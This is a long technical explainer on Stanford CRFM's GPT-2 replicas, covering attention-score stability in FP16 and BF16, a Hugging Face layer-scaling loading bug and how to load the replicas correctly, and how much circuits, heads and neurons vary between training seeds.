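BF16 is another 16-bit format. It has the same range as FP32, so attention scores of 65,536 don't overflow, and training no longer needs loss scaling, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. But it is less precise than FP16. Stanford CRFM knew about BF16 in 2021, but its software didn't support it yet. AMD's guide now has BF16 on and FP16 off by default. But *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues for returning to FP16 in reinforcement learning and points out that loss scaling is now a standard feature that takes a line or two to switch on.

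BF16 prevents the overflow, but the attention scores can still grow. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models similar to GPT-2 in BF16, from a few million parameters to more than a billion, with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At high learning rates, the scores grew until the softmax put nearly all the attention on a single token, and the loss diverged without any overflow. The scores grew because the queries and keys got larger, not because they pointed in more similar directions. Wortsman and colleagues suspect this happens because a score depends on both the query and key weights, so doubling both makes it four times as large.

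Wortsman and colleagues' results partly explain when the instability arises. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates, which fits Stanford's experience that larger models had more trouble. But the two problems differ. Stanford's models trained well in FP32, so for them the growth was apparently harmless until it hit the FP16 limit. Many of the runs that diverged in Wortsman and colleagues' study also used learning rates far above the 0.0006 in Mistral's example settings for GPT-2 small.

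The same study gives reason to doubt that layer scaling does much to limit growth. Wortsman and colleagues tried dividing the scores by d instead of √d, which for 64-entry heads divides them by an extra 8, as layer scaling does in layer 8. Their models still needed another remedy at high learning rates. They also typically found the largest scores in the first layer, where layer scaling divides by 1 and so has no effect. The replicas may not follow the same pattern, because Wortsman and colleagues' models differed from GPT-2 in some ways, such as how they encode token positions.

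The remedy that worked was to normalise the queries and keys before taking their dot product. In a simple version, the program rescales each query and key so that the average of its squared entries is 1. A vector with d entries then has length √d, so the dot product of two such vectors can't exceed d. Dividing by √d gives a score of at most √d, or 8 for heads with 64 entries. With normalisation, Wortsman and colleagues trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3, which is 500 times the peak rate in Mistral's example. The model reached a low loss, so the answer to Stanford's question about design seems to be yes.

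Normalisation has since become common. OLMo 2, a family of open language models, uses it as one of several stability measures. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the gradients of OLMo 2's predecessor grew gradually during training and also spiked, often just before the loss did.

Most versions of QK normalisation multiply the normalised queries and keys by learned factors, which removes the hard limit of √d on attention scores. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the largest score then grew slowly and levelled off. But in a BF16 run of *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model that makes predictions from tables, the learned factors kept growing with little sign of trouble in the loss, and its developers eventually removed them.

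Whether each head is normalised separately also matters. OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, normalises the queries of all the heads in a layer together, and likewise the keys. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that in a model trained this way, a few heads came to dominate and their scores kept growing. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. Wortsman and colleagues had also got better results with separate normalisation.

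Some developers clip the weights instead. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) describes QK-clip, a method from the same year that shrinks the query and key weights whenever the scores pass a threshold. In NVIDIA's version, the default threshold is 100. If the largest score after division by √d is 400, the program multiplies the query and key weights by 0.5 each, which brings the score back to 100. This threshold is meant to keep training stable rather than to prevent overflow, since in FP16 a score in a 64-entry head could reach about 8,000 after division before its dot product overflowed. *QK-Normed MLA* compares clipping with normalisation in models with 400 million parameters. The largest score hovered near the threshold with clipping but stayed lower with normalisation, and the normalised models had fewer large spikes in their gradients.

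NVIDIA's software now supports 8-bit training and has a 4-bit mode. By default, the 8-bit mode keeps the attention dot product in a more precise format.

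## How do the replicas differ from OpenAI's GPT-2, and how should they be loaded?

A replica has the same layers, heads, vocabulary and number of parameters as OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size. But Stanford trained it on different text, and it divides its attention scores by the layer number, which OpenAI's model doesn't do. For more than a year and a half, Hugging Face's Transformers library skipped that division by default, so anyone loading a replica should check which version of the library they have.

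### The two models side by side

| | Stanford replicas | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | OpenWebText (public) | WebText (unpublished) |
| Length of training | 400,000 steps, probably about 210 billion tokens | unknown |
| Marker between documents | apparently none | probably an end-of-text token |
| Dropout | 0.1 | not known for certain |
| Precision during training | mostly FP16, attention scores in FP32 | unknown |
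| Precision of the weights on Hugging Face | FP16 | FP32 |
| Attention scores divided by | √d and the layer number | √d |
| Models per size | five | one |

The difference in training text affects test results. Mintlify's *reproducing gpt2*, a guide to the compact training program nanoGPT, reports that OpenAI's small model has a loss of about 3.11 on OpenWebText, while a model of the same size that nanoGPT trained on OpenWebText reaches about 2.85. These losses correspond to perplexities, or exp(loss), of about 22 and 17. Further training on OpenWebText also lowers the loss of OpenAI's model, so at least part of the gap comes from the training data. A replica would probably score closer to 2.85 than to 3.11, though nanoGPT used no dropout and trained for about 300 billion tokens. A lower loss on OpenWebText wouldn't make the replica a better model in general.

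Stanford CRFM (2021) published its evaluation of the ten models as a chart, without giving the numbers in the text. A fairer test would use text from outside both training sets. Thomas ran this kind of test on OpenAI's models for a series of blog posts about training GPT-2-style models. He measured a loss of 3.50 for the small model and 3.23 for the medium one on FineWeb, a more recent collection of web pages. He didn't test any replicas, but anyone could run them on the same text.

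Two models with equal losses aren't necessarily interchangeable. Thomas also fine-tuned his models and OpenAI's to follow instructions, and had another language model mark their answers out of 100. OpenAI's small model scored 26.7 and the best of his scored 20.7, although three of his models had a lower loss than OpenAI's on FineWeb.

In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) suspected that the main reason was the length of training. He had trained his models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing, and thought OpenAI had probably used far more. The replicas also went far beyond 20. If each step used 512 sequences, a small replica processed about 1,700 tokens per parameter, most of them repeats. It is unclear whether the replicas or OpenAI's models trained for longer.

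The replicas may also differ from OpenAI's GPT-2 in how they end a text. Mistral's code joins web pages without a marker between them, whereas Thomas believes that OpenAI separated its documents with the end-of-text token. If the 2021 runs used the same code, the replicas had almost no training on that token as an input and were not trained to predict it. A replica would then be unlikely to end a text, and may continue with an unrelated page where OpenAI's model might stop.

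The replicas may have used the same dropout rate as OpenAI's GPT-2. Their rate was 0.1, which is also the default in Hugging Face's settings for GPT-2, but those settings apply when someone trains the model further and don't prove what OpenAI did in 2019. Thomas trained a single pair of models, one with dropout and one without, and the one with dropout had the higher loss (3.48 against 3.42). Both were trained without repeating any text, though, and dropout could well help a model that trains on the same text 23 times.

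On Hugging Face, OpenAI's small model is stored in FP32 and the replicas are stored in FP16. At four bytes per value, the OpenAI model's parameters take up 498 MB and its stored attention masks take up 50 MB, which together match the file's size of 548 MB. Rounding to FP16 changes all but the tiniest weights by at most 0.05%, which is negligible for most purposes, and converting the replicas' files back to FP32 doesn't restore the lost digits. The precision OpenAI used in training can't be determined from its file, because a program can train mostly in FP16 and still save its weights in FP32.

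### Why layer scaling adds no new functions

In layer ℓ, a head computes the query at position i as W_Q x_i + b_Q, where x_i is the normalised residual-stream vector, W_Q is the matrix of query weights and b_Q is a learned vector, the query bias. With layer scaling, its score against the key k_j is

(W_Q x_i + b_Q) · k_j / (ℓ√d) = [(W_Q/ℓ) x_i + b_Q/ℓ] · k_j / √d.

The right-hand side is the attention formula of OpenAI's GPT-2, with query weights W_Q/ℓ and query bias b_Q/ℓ. Dividing the query weights and biases in each layer by the layer number therefore turns a replica into an ordinary GPT-2, and multiplying them by the layer number turns an ordinary GPT-2 into a layer-scaled one. So the two designs can compute the same functions, apart from rounding.

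They still learn differently, because training adjusts W_Q, while the model's behaviour depends on W_Q/ℓ. Call the second quantity A, the effective query weights. Write u for AdamW's averaged gradient divided by its typical size, the m/(√v + 10⁻⁸) of the training recipe. In an ordinary GPT-2, one step changes the query weights by

A ← A − η(u + 0.1A).

In a replica, the same rule applies to W_Q. Dividing both sides by ℓ gives

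A ← A − η(u/ℓ + 0.1A).

Layer scaling divides the gradient of W_Q by ℓ, but this hardly affects u because the division by √v cancels it. In layer 12, the gradient therefore moves the effective query weights a twelfth as far per step as in an ordinary GPT-2, while weight decay shrinks them at the same rate. The effective weights also start out 12 times smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.0017 instead of GPT-2's usual 0.02.

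All this pushes the later layers towards small effective weights and so towards more evenly spread attention. It is hard to say how much of this effect remains after 400,000 steps, because Stanford released no matching runs without layer scaling.

Researchers who read the query and key weights directly also have to allow for the factor. If a replica and an ordinary GPT-2 have identical attention and identical keys in layer 12, the replica's query weights will be 12 times as large, and someone who compares the raw numbers might conclude that its attention is much sharper. In the last layer of a medium replica, the factor is 24. It doesn't affect comparisons of direction alone, such as cosine similarity, because it changes only the size of the weights. The input and output weights of neurons don't contain the factor.

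### The loading error in Transformers

The Transformers library can compute attention in several ways, called backends. The eager backend carries out the steps of the formula one after another. SDPA (a PyTorch function) and FlashAttention combine the steps into a single faster routine. Both divide the scores only by √d unless the calling code specifies another scale.

The library's GPT-2 code didn't pass the scale to these two backends, as Hugging Face's *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* explains. Layer scaling therefore had no effect with either of them, even when a model's configuration file enabled it, and users got no warning. Hugging Face fixed this in early March 2026 (issue 44380, pull request 44397). The code now computes one combined scaling factor when it creates each attention layer and passes that factor to every backend.

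The correction doesn't list the affected versions, but a question on Hugging Face's forum, *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, helps to date the problem. The user reports that a small relative of GPT-2 gave different outputs in version 4.42.0 than in 4.41.0. Another user suggested that the cause was a new default, SDPA, and switching back to eager attention restored the old outputs. That case concerned padding tokens, not layer scaling, but the new default means that replicas loaded with default settings were probably wrong from version 4.42.0, released in June 2024, until the correction. FlashAttention support for GPT-2 is slightly older, but users had to select it.

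The configuration that Stanford CRFM published for Celebrimbor, a medium replica, turns on layer scaling by setting `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx` to true, and it also sets `reorder_and_upcast_attn` to true. The other replicas appear to have the same settings. The configuration file in Stanford CRFM's *eowyn-gpt2-medium-x777* is 998 bytes long, the same length as Celebrimbor's settings with Eowyn's name in them. Because "false" is one character longer than "true", turning off either setting would have made the file 999 bytes. The file sizes for Alias and Battlestar are also consistent with these settings, provided the files lack two obsolete entries that don't affect attention.

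The fast backends also skipped upcasting, because the library does it in a separate function that is part of the eager calculation. This matters much less, since upcasting does nothing when the whole model already runs in FP32, and FlashAttention keeps its scores in FP32 even when the queries and keys are in FP16.

Leaving out layer scaling can change attention drastically. Suppose a query in layer 12 has two keys to choose from, and their scores after division by √d are 12 and 0. Layer scaling turns these into 1 and 0. The softmax then gives weights of

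e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73 and e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.27.

Without layer scaling, the scores stay at 12 and 0, and the first key gets a weight of 0.999994, so the head copies almost everything from one token when it should have blended information from two. The error grows with depth, as the same example shows for other layers. In each row, the correct scores are 1 and 0.

| Layer | Correct weight of the first key | Weight without layer scaling |
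|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.9997 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.999994 |

OpenAI's weights load correctly in the affected versions because they only need the division by √d. Someone who ran both models through the same script would therefore have compared a correct GPT-2 with a distorted replica, and could easily have attributed the difference to training.

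Fine-tuning in an affected version adapts the replica to attention without layer scaling but leaves the scaling enabled in its configuration file. A corrected version will then apply the scaling to weights that were fine-tuned without it. The same mismatch affects new models trained from scratch with the setting on, if they used one of the fast backends.

Whether the error affected a study depends on the version and backend its code used. Gurnee and colleagues' study of universal neurons came out in January 2024, before SDPA became the default.

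### How to load a replica safely

The simplest precaution is to ask for eager attention, which applies layer scaling in affected and corrected versions alike. This loads Battlestar as it was after 300,000 steps:

```python
from transformers import GPT2LMHeadModel

model = GPT2LMHeadModel.from_pretrained(
    "stanford-crfm/battlestar-gpt2-small-x49",
    revision="checkpoint-300000",
    attn_implementation="eager",
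).float()
```

The `revision` argument selects the checkpoint, and leaving it out loads the finished model. The last line converts the weights to FP32. The loading example in Stanford CRFM's code repository uses the name `stanford-crfm/eowyn-x777-checkpoint-400000`, which doesn't match the current repositories. Celebrimbor's configuration turns off the cache that speeds up text generation, so passing `use_cache=True` is worthwhile when generating long texts.

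The faster backends are also safe with a corrected version of the library. Users can check an installation by running the same text through a replica with eager attention and with the default backend, then comparing the outputs. Hugging Face's tests for the correction allow differences of roughly 0.0001 between eager and SDPA, and 0.01 between eager and FlashAttention. A missing layer scale should produce much larger differences.

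Another option is to build the factor into the weights, using the equivalence above. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code stores each layer's query, key and value weights side by side in one matrix, `c_attn`. The queries use the first 768 columns of this matrix and the first 768 entries of its bias in a small replica, and the first 1,024 of each in a medium one. Dividing these by the layer number in FP32, setting `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx` to false, then saving and reloading the model produces an ordinary GPT-2 that also works in software without support for layer scaling. If the setting stays on, the code will divide by the layer number twice.

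### Replicas in TransformerLens

HookedTransformer, the older of TransformerLens' two interfaces, copies a model's weights into its own code and computes attention itself, so the error in Hugging Face's fast backends doesn't affect it. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) divides the attention scores by √d, and also by the layer number if layer scaling is on. Layer scaling is off by default, but the loading code should take the setting from Stanford's configuration. Users can confirm this by checking that `model.cfg.scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx` is true. This is worth checking because the same page, a coverage report for the project's automated tests, lists the layer-scaling line as never run.

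HookedTransformer also has a shortcut, `QK`, that returns the product of a head's query and key weights without dividing it by √d or the layer number. Comparing the product's size across layers, or between a replica and OpenAI's model, requires dividing by the layer number first.

The newer interface, TransformerBridge, uses the Hugging Face model directly instead of a copy, so the installed version of Transformers and the backend may affect whether it applies layer scaling. Until the documentation clarifies this, users should compare TransformerBridge's outputs with those of HookedTransformer or eager attention.

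By default, TransformerLens puts the end-of-text token in front of any text a user passes in. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026) explains that attention heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing else to attend to, so the extra token tends to give better results even in models trained without one. The token was probably common in the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 but apparently very rare in that of the replicas, so the default does not treat the two families of models equally. A careful comparison would run both models with and without the token (`prepend_bos=False` leaves it out) and check that the finding holds either way.

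### What could explain a difference from OpenAI's model

Suppose a researcher loads both models correctly and finds that attention in the last layers is more evenly spread in the replicas than in OpenAI's GPT-2. Layer scaling could explain this because it affects how the query weights learn. So could the training text, which also differs, or the length of training, dropout and precision, which may differ. Separating these causes would require new training runs, such as five that follow Stanford's recipe without layer scaling.

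A difference might also be due to chance, since OpenAI's model comes from a single run. The five replicas of the same size give some idea of how much a measurement varies between runs. If OpenAI's model falls within their range, there may be nothing to explain. Falling just outside the range isn't strong evidence of a real difference, because a sixth run of Stanford's recipe would have the highest or lowest value of the six one time in three. A convincing difference has to be large compared with the spread among the replicas.

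Model size can't explain a difference, and layer scaling can't have put anything out of a replica's reach.

Similarities between the replicas and OpenAI's GPT-2 are easier to interpret than differences. If a neuron appears in all five replicas and in OpenAI's GPT-2, it doesn't depend on Stanford's exact dataset or on layer scaling, whatever OpenAI's undisclosed settings were.

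## How much do runs that differ only in their seed differ?

Runs that differ only in their seed usually end with nearly the same loss. But they often answer individual questions differently, and they can use different attention heads for the same task. Few papers have compared all five replicas of one size, so some of the evidence comes from other sets of repeated runs.

### Other sets of repeated runs

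Two months before Stanford's announcement, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) presented 25 copies of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next token. The copies differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training examples.

The paper also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to put error bars on a result from several seeds. It repeatedly draws random samples of the runs and the test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results indicates how much the finding depends on the particular seeds and examples. The method would also work on the replicas, although five runs are a small sample.

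The closest later counterpart to the replicas is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extends Pythia, a family of next-token models from EleutherAI. *PolyPythias* adds nine seeds at each of five model sizes, making 45 new runs and bringing the total to ten per size. Each run trained for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens on the Pile, a public collection of English text. The new runs have about 7,000 checkpoints in total.

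| | MultiBERTs | Stanford replicas | PolyPythias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | one | 124M and 355M | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M |
| Runs per size | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Checkpoints per run | 28 for five runs, only the final model for the rest | 609 | 154 |

PolyPythias has more runs and model sizes, but the replicas have many more checkpoints from early in training. Over roughly the first 10 billion tokens, a PolyPythias run has 16 checkpoints, while a replica has 229 if its batches contained 512 sequences.

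### Loss and failed runs

Stanford CRFM published the replicas' exact losses only on its training dashboards, but a more recent experiment on OpenWebText gives some idea of how much they might vary. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, or losses of 2.94 to 2.98, a spread of 0.04. The other three were clearly worse, with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, or losses of 3.07, 3.19 and 3.68.

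These runs may have been less stable than Stanford's because they used batches of 16 sequences, which make each update noisier than the batches of 512 that Stanford probably used. The researchers excluded the three failed runs before measuring interpretability, because a broken model can seem deceptively easy to interpret. Excluding suspect runs is sensible with the replicas too, since Stanford CRFM suspected flaws in those with low loss scales.

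In PolyPythias, accuracy was similar across seeds except in two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. Training loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly in both. To find outliers, van der Wal and colleagues used four multiple-choice and word-prediction tests and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size.

That rule can't find an outlier among five runs. In a group of n runs, no run can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. The limit is 2.85 for ten runs but only 1.79 for five. Comparing each replica with the other four avoids this limit.

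Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the weights. For each checkpoint they calculated statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs went through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one. They first deviated from the usual order long before their accuracy worsened.

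This analysis isn't yet practical as an early warning. It needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, and its data included only two bad runs. The same analysis could show whether the replicas with low loss scales also followed an unusual path.

### Same accuracy, different answers

Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run of the same size, using Cohen's κ:

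κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the models use four answer options equally often, c is 0.25, and at a κ of 0.5, two runs with nearly the same accuracy would give different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

Agreement was higher early on, with a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at that point. High agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that they have learned the same thing.

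Nobody appears to have measured this kind of agreement among the replicas. But He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested the five small replicas and OpenAI's GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification, in which a model should continue a sentence like "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a book to" with "Anna". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other.

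The five replicas were right on 98.9% to 99.8% of 4,096 prompts, and OpenAI's model was right on 99.6%. All six are very good at the task, but some replicas made several times as many mistakes as others. Battlestar made about 45 and Expanse about eight.

### The indirect-object circuit in the replicas

*Interpretability in the Wild*, one of the best-known studies of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, traces the model's answer on this task to a circuit of 28 attention heads in seven classes. Name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name ("S" stands for the subject, Paul in the example). According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the S-inhibition heads' signal is mostly about whether to ignore the first or the second name in the sentence.

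He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that could change a model's answer. Their test works like this:

1. Take two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that they have different right answers.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads at the last token.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace those heads' outputs with the saved ones.
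4. Count a success if the model now gives the second prompt's answer a higher probability than the first's.

They tried each of the 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tried larger sets of heads drawn from the 14 most influential. Their code applied layer scaling to the replicas, so the loading error in Hugging Face's library didn't affect the results.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three heads | Smallest set above 90% |
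|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Battlestar | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Caprica | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Darkmatter | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Expanse | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

The labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from 0, so head 8.4 is in the ninth layer. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, like a neuron's, so the fact that Caprica and Expanse both use a head labelled 8.7 is not evidence that the two heads match.

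In every replica, exactly one pair of heads passes the 90% mark, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The same two roles may therefore have developed in all five runs, but in differently numbered heads. For example, the earlier head might do S-inhibition and the later one move names. He and colleagues didn't report what the replicas' heads do, so this is a guess.

They conclude that equally accurate models use different circuits. The evidence for this among the replicas is fairly weak. All five need two heads at a threshold of 90%. At 95%, Battlestar and Darkmatter need three and the others still need two, but that difference depends on the threshold. Battlestar and Darkmatter also only narrowly reach 90% with two heads, and their best pairs could well fall below it on a new sample of prompts.

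The number of heads needed can also change within a run. Over the second half of Alias's training, the success rate of its best pair of heads moved between 93.7% and 96.3%, while Alias's accuracy on the task stayed above 98%. At a threshold of 95%, the number needed therefore went from two to three and back. Some of the variation between finished replicas may also come from when training stopped.

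The replicas differ much more clearly from OpenAI's model. Their best pairs average 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, while OpenAI's best pair reaches 46.6%. All three heads in the smallest set for OpenAI's model are S-inhibition heads. The seed alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but any of training text, layer scaling or length of training could.

The test also covers only part of the published circuit. He and colleagues replaced outputs at the last token, but some of the 28 heads act at earlier positions, so their result doesn't mean that the replicas do the whole task with two heads. Nobody appears to have mapped the full circuit in a replica.

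### Other attention heads

An induction head continues repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses this as its working definition. Induction heads usually depend on a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it.

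There seems to be no published seed-by-seed comparison of previous-token heads or induction heads in the replicas. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports on both types in a different set of small models, trained with several seeds. Every run had both types, but some had one of each and others had two.

The timing of changes during training can be very similar across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention to the previous token in the smallest PolyPythias model began to change around step 1,000 with every seed.

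Copy-suppression heads keep a model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head then attends to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one such head in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and found that this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

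Copy suppression is the only head type that shows some sign of recurring in the replicas. McDougall and colleagues wrote that the strongest negative heads they had found, which mainly lower the probability of particular tokens, were in GPT-2 small and the Stanford models. They gave no results for individual replicas, so it is unclear how many of the ten have such a head.

One of their theories is that negative heads might correct a side effect of using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, as GPT-2 and the replicas do. Sharing this matrix tends to make a model predict the current token again. But the researchers also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which don't share the matrix, so this can't be the whole explanation. They suggested using checkpoints to see whether negative heads form at the same time as copying, and the replicas would suit that test well.

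Another well-known circuit in OpenAI's GPT-2 small helps the model complete a range of years with a later year. Given "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", the model assigns higher probability to endings above 32. There appears to be no published test of this circuit on the replicas.

Bali, Stanley and others compared all the heads in a model instead of looking for known types. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), they trained their own models, including five runs of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText and 50 runs of each of several smaller designs. They defined the stability of head i in one run as

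S_i = average over the other runs of max_j sim(i, j)

where j runs over the heads in the same layer of the other run. The similarity sim(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention weights, averaged over a set of prompts. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same attention pattern.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one model with eight layers, the average stability score fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the last layer. The dip was larger in deeper models. The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads did. Training with AdamW, which Stanford's settings also specify, made the heads considerably more stable than training with Adam.

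Part of the dip may come from how the score works. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head that resembles many others will easily match one in another run, even if the two have different functions. The middle layers may therefore look less stable partly because their heads have fewer good matches by chance.

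### Starting weights or data order?

Like the replicas, the main PolyPythias runs can't be used to separate these two effects. Each new seed also changed the contents of the training sequences as well as their order, because the program shuffled the documents before joining them and cutting them into sequences. Mistral's code appears to reorder the same sequences.

The PolyPythias release includes six extra runs of the 160-million-parameter model. Three change only the data, and three change only the starting weights. The paper lists these runs but doesn't report a comparison, so it doesn't show which change matters more. Researchers can download the models and compare them, but with three runs of each kind, only a large difference would be clear.

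### What five runs can show

Suppose a share p of all possible seeds would produce a certain feature, such as an induction head. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them have the feature is pⁿ. When all n do have it, the 95% one-sided lower bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the feature | Lower bound on its frequency among seeds |
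|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 50 | 94% |

A feature found in OpenAI's single model could thus be quite rare among seeds, but one found in all five replicas of a size probably appears with most seeds. Mixed results are much less informative. If three of the five replicas have a feature, the two-sided 95% interval for its frequency among seeds is 15% to 95%.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for five replicas of the same size, as long as Stanford didn't choose which runs to release based on their results. It is harder to justify for all ten, because a small and a medium replica with the same seed may have been trained on text in the same order, and a feature may be more common at one size than at the other. The bound applies only to new seeds of Stanford's recipe, not to models trained on other text.

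The researcher also has to choose the feature before looking at the runs. Among 1,000 features that each appear with half of all seeds, about 31 would appear in all five runs by chance. A search for features common to all five runs would find these too, and the 55% bound would be wrong for each of them.

Rare failures are easy to miss with only five runs. If one seed in ten led to a bad model, all five runs would still turn out well 59% of the time. If one in five did, which is the share of outliers among the largest PolyPythias models, all five would turn out well a third of the time. At 95% confidence, five good runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one seed in twenty fails would take 59 runs without a failure.

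## How many neurons recur across the runs?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the five runs of each size neuron by neuron and found that about 4% of the neurons in a small replica, and about 1.3% in a medium one, have a close counterpart in the other four runs. These figures depend on a threshold the researchers chose, and they don't show that the rest of each model is different, because two runs can learn the same thing but spread it over their neurons differently.

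### How to find a neuron's counterpart

The search starts from one reference run, Arwen for the medium models and Alias for the small ones. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set through all five models of each size, in pieces of 512 tokens. They used every neuron's activation on every token except newlines, padding and the marker at the start of a text.

Two neurons in different runs are similar if their activations rise and fall together. The measure is the Pearson correlation,

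ρ_ij = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where v_i is the activation of neuron i on a token, μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. A correlation of 1 means that one neuron's activation is a perfect linear guide to the other's, and 0 means that it is no guide at all. Scale doesn't matter, so a neuron can match another whose activations are all twice as large.

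The researchers calculated each Arwen neuron's correlation with every neuron in Beren, across all layers, and kept the highest. They then compared Arwen with Celebrimbor, Durin and Eowyn in the same way.

With 98,304 candidates, the best match may look fairly good even if the neuron has no real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by replacing the 4,096 neurons in a layer of the comparison run with 4,096 mixtures, each a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons in that layer. Together, the mixtures hold the same information as the neurons. If single neurons were no more special than arbitrary combinations, a neuron in Arwen would match a mixture as well as it matches a neuron.

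The excess correlation of neuron i is the average advantage of neurons over mixtures in the four comparison runs:

ϱ_i = ¼ Σ_m (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij)

Here m indexes the four comparison runs, ρ_ij is the correlation with neuron j of run m, and ρ̄_ij is the correlation with mixture j of the same run. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for one neuron in Arwen.

| Comparison run | Best neuron | Best mixture | Difference |
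|---|---|---|---|
| Beren | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Celebrimbor | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Durin | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Eowyn | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

This neuron counts as universal because its excess correlation of 0.59 is above the threshold of 0.5. If the best random mixtures had reached 0.35, its excess correlation would have been 0.44 and it would not have counted, even with equally good matches among neurons. A neuron that recurs in every run can therefore fall below the threshold if its signal is also easy to find in random mixtures.

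### Doing it without storing the activations

Storing the activations of two medium models would take 98,304 neurons × 100 million tokens × 2 models × 2 bytes, or about 39 terabytes. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by keeping running sums, because the correlation of two neurons with activations x and y on n tokens is also

ρ = (Σxy − n x̄ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n x̄²) √(Σy² − n ȳ²))

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. Suppose that on five tokens (again with invented numbers) one neuron's activations are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 1, and the other's are 0, 1, 3, 0 and 1. Both means are 1, Σx² is 17, Σy² is 11 and Σxy is 13. The correlation is (13 − 5) / (√12 × √6) = 0.94. The program can add each token to the sums and then forget it.

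Comparing two whole models requires storing a mean and a sum of squares for each neuron, and a sum of products for each pair of neurons. The sums of products take up nearly all the space. There are 98,304² of them, or 9.7 billion, and at four bytes each they take 39 gigabytes, however much text the researchers use. Storing the activations would take a thousand times as much.

The paper lists the storage for the activations as 36 petabytes, which is about a thousand times too high. The prefix is probably wrong, since the correct figure of 39 terabytes equals 36 tebibytes (units of 2⁴⁰ bytes).

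### The counts

Gurnee and colleagues ran the same analysis on Pythia-160M, a model of GPT-2 small's dimensions.

| Reference model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Alias) | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
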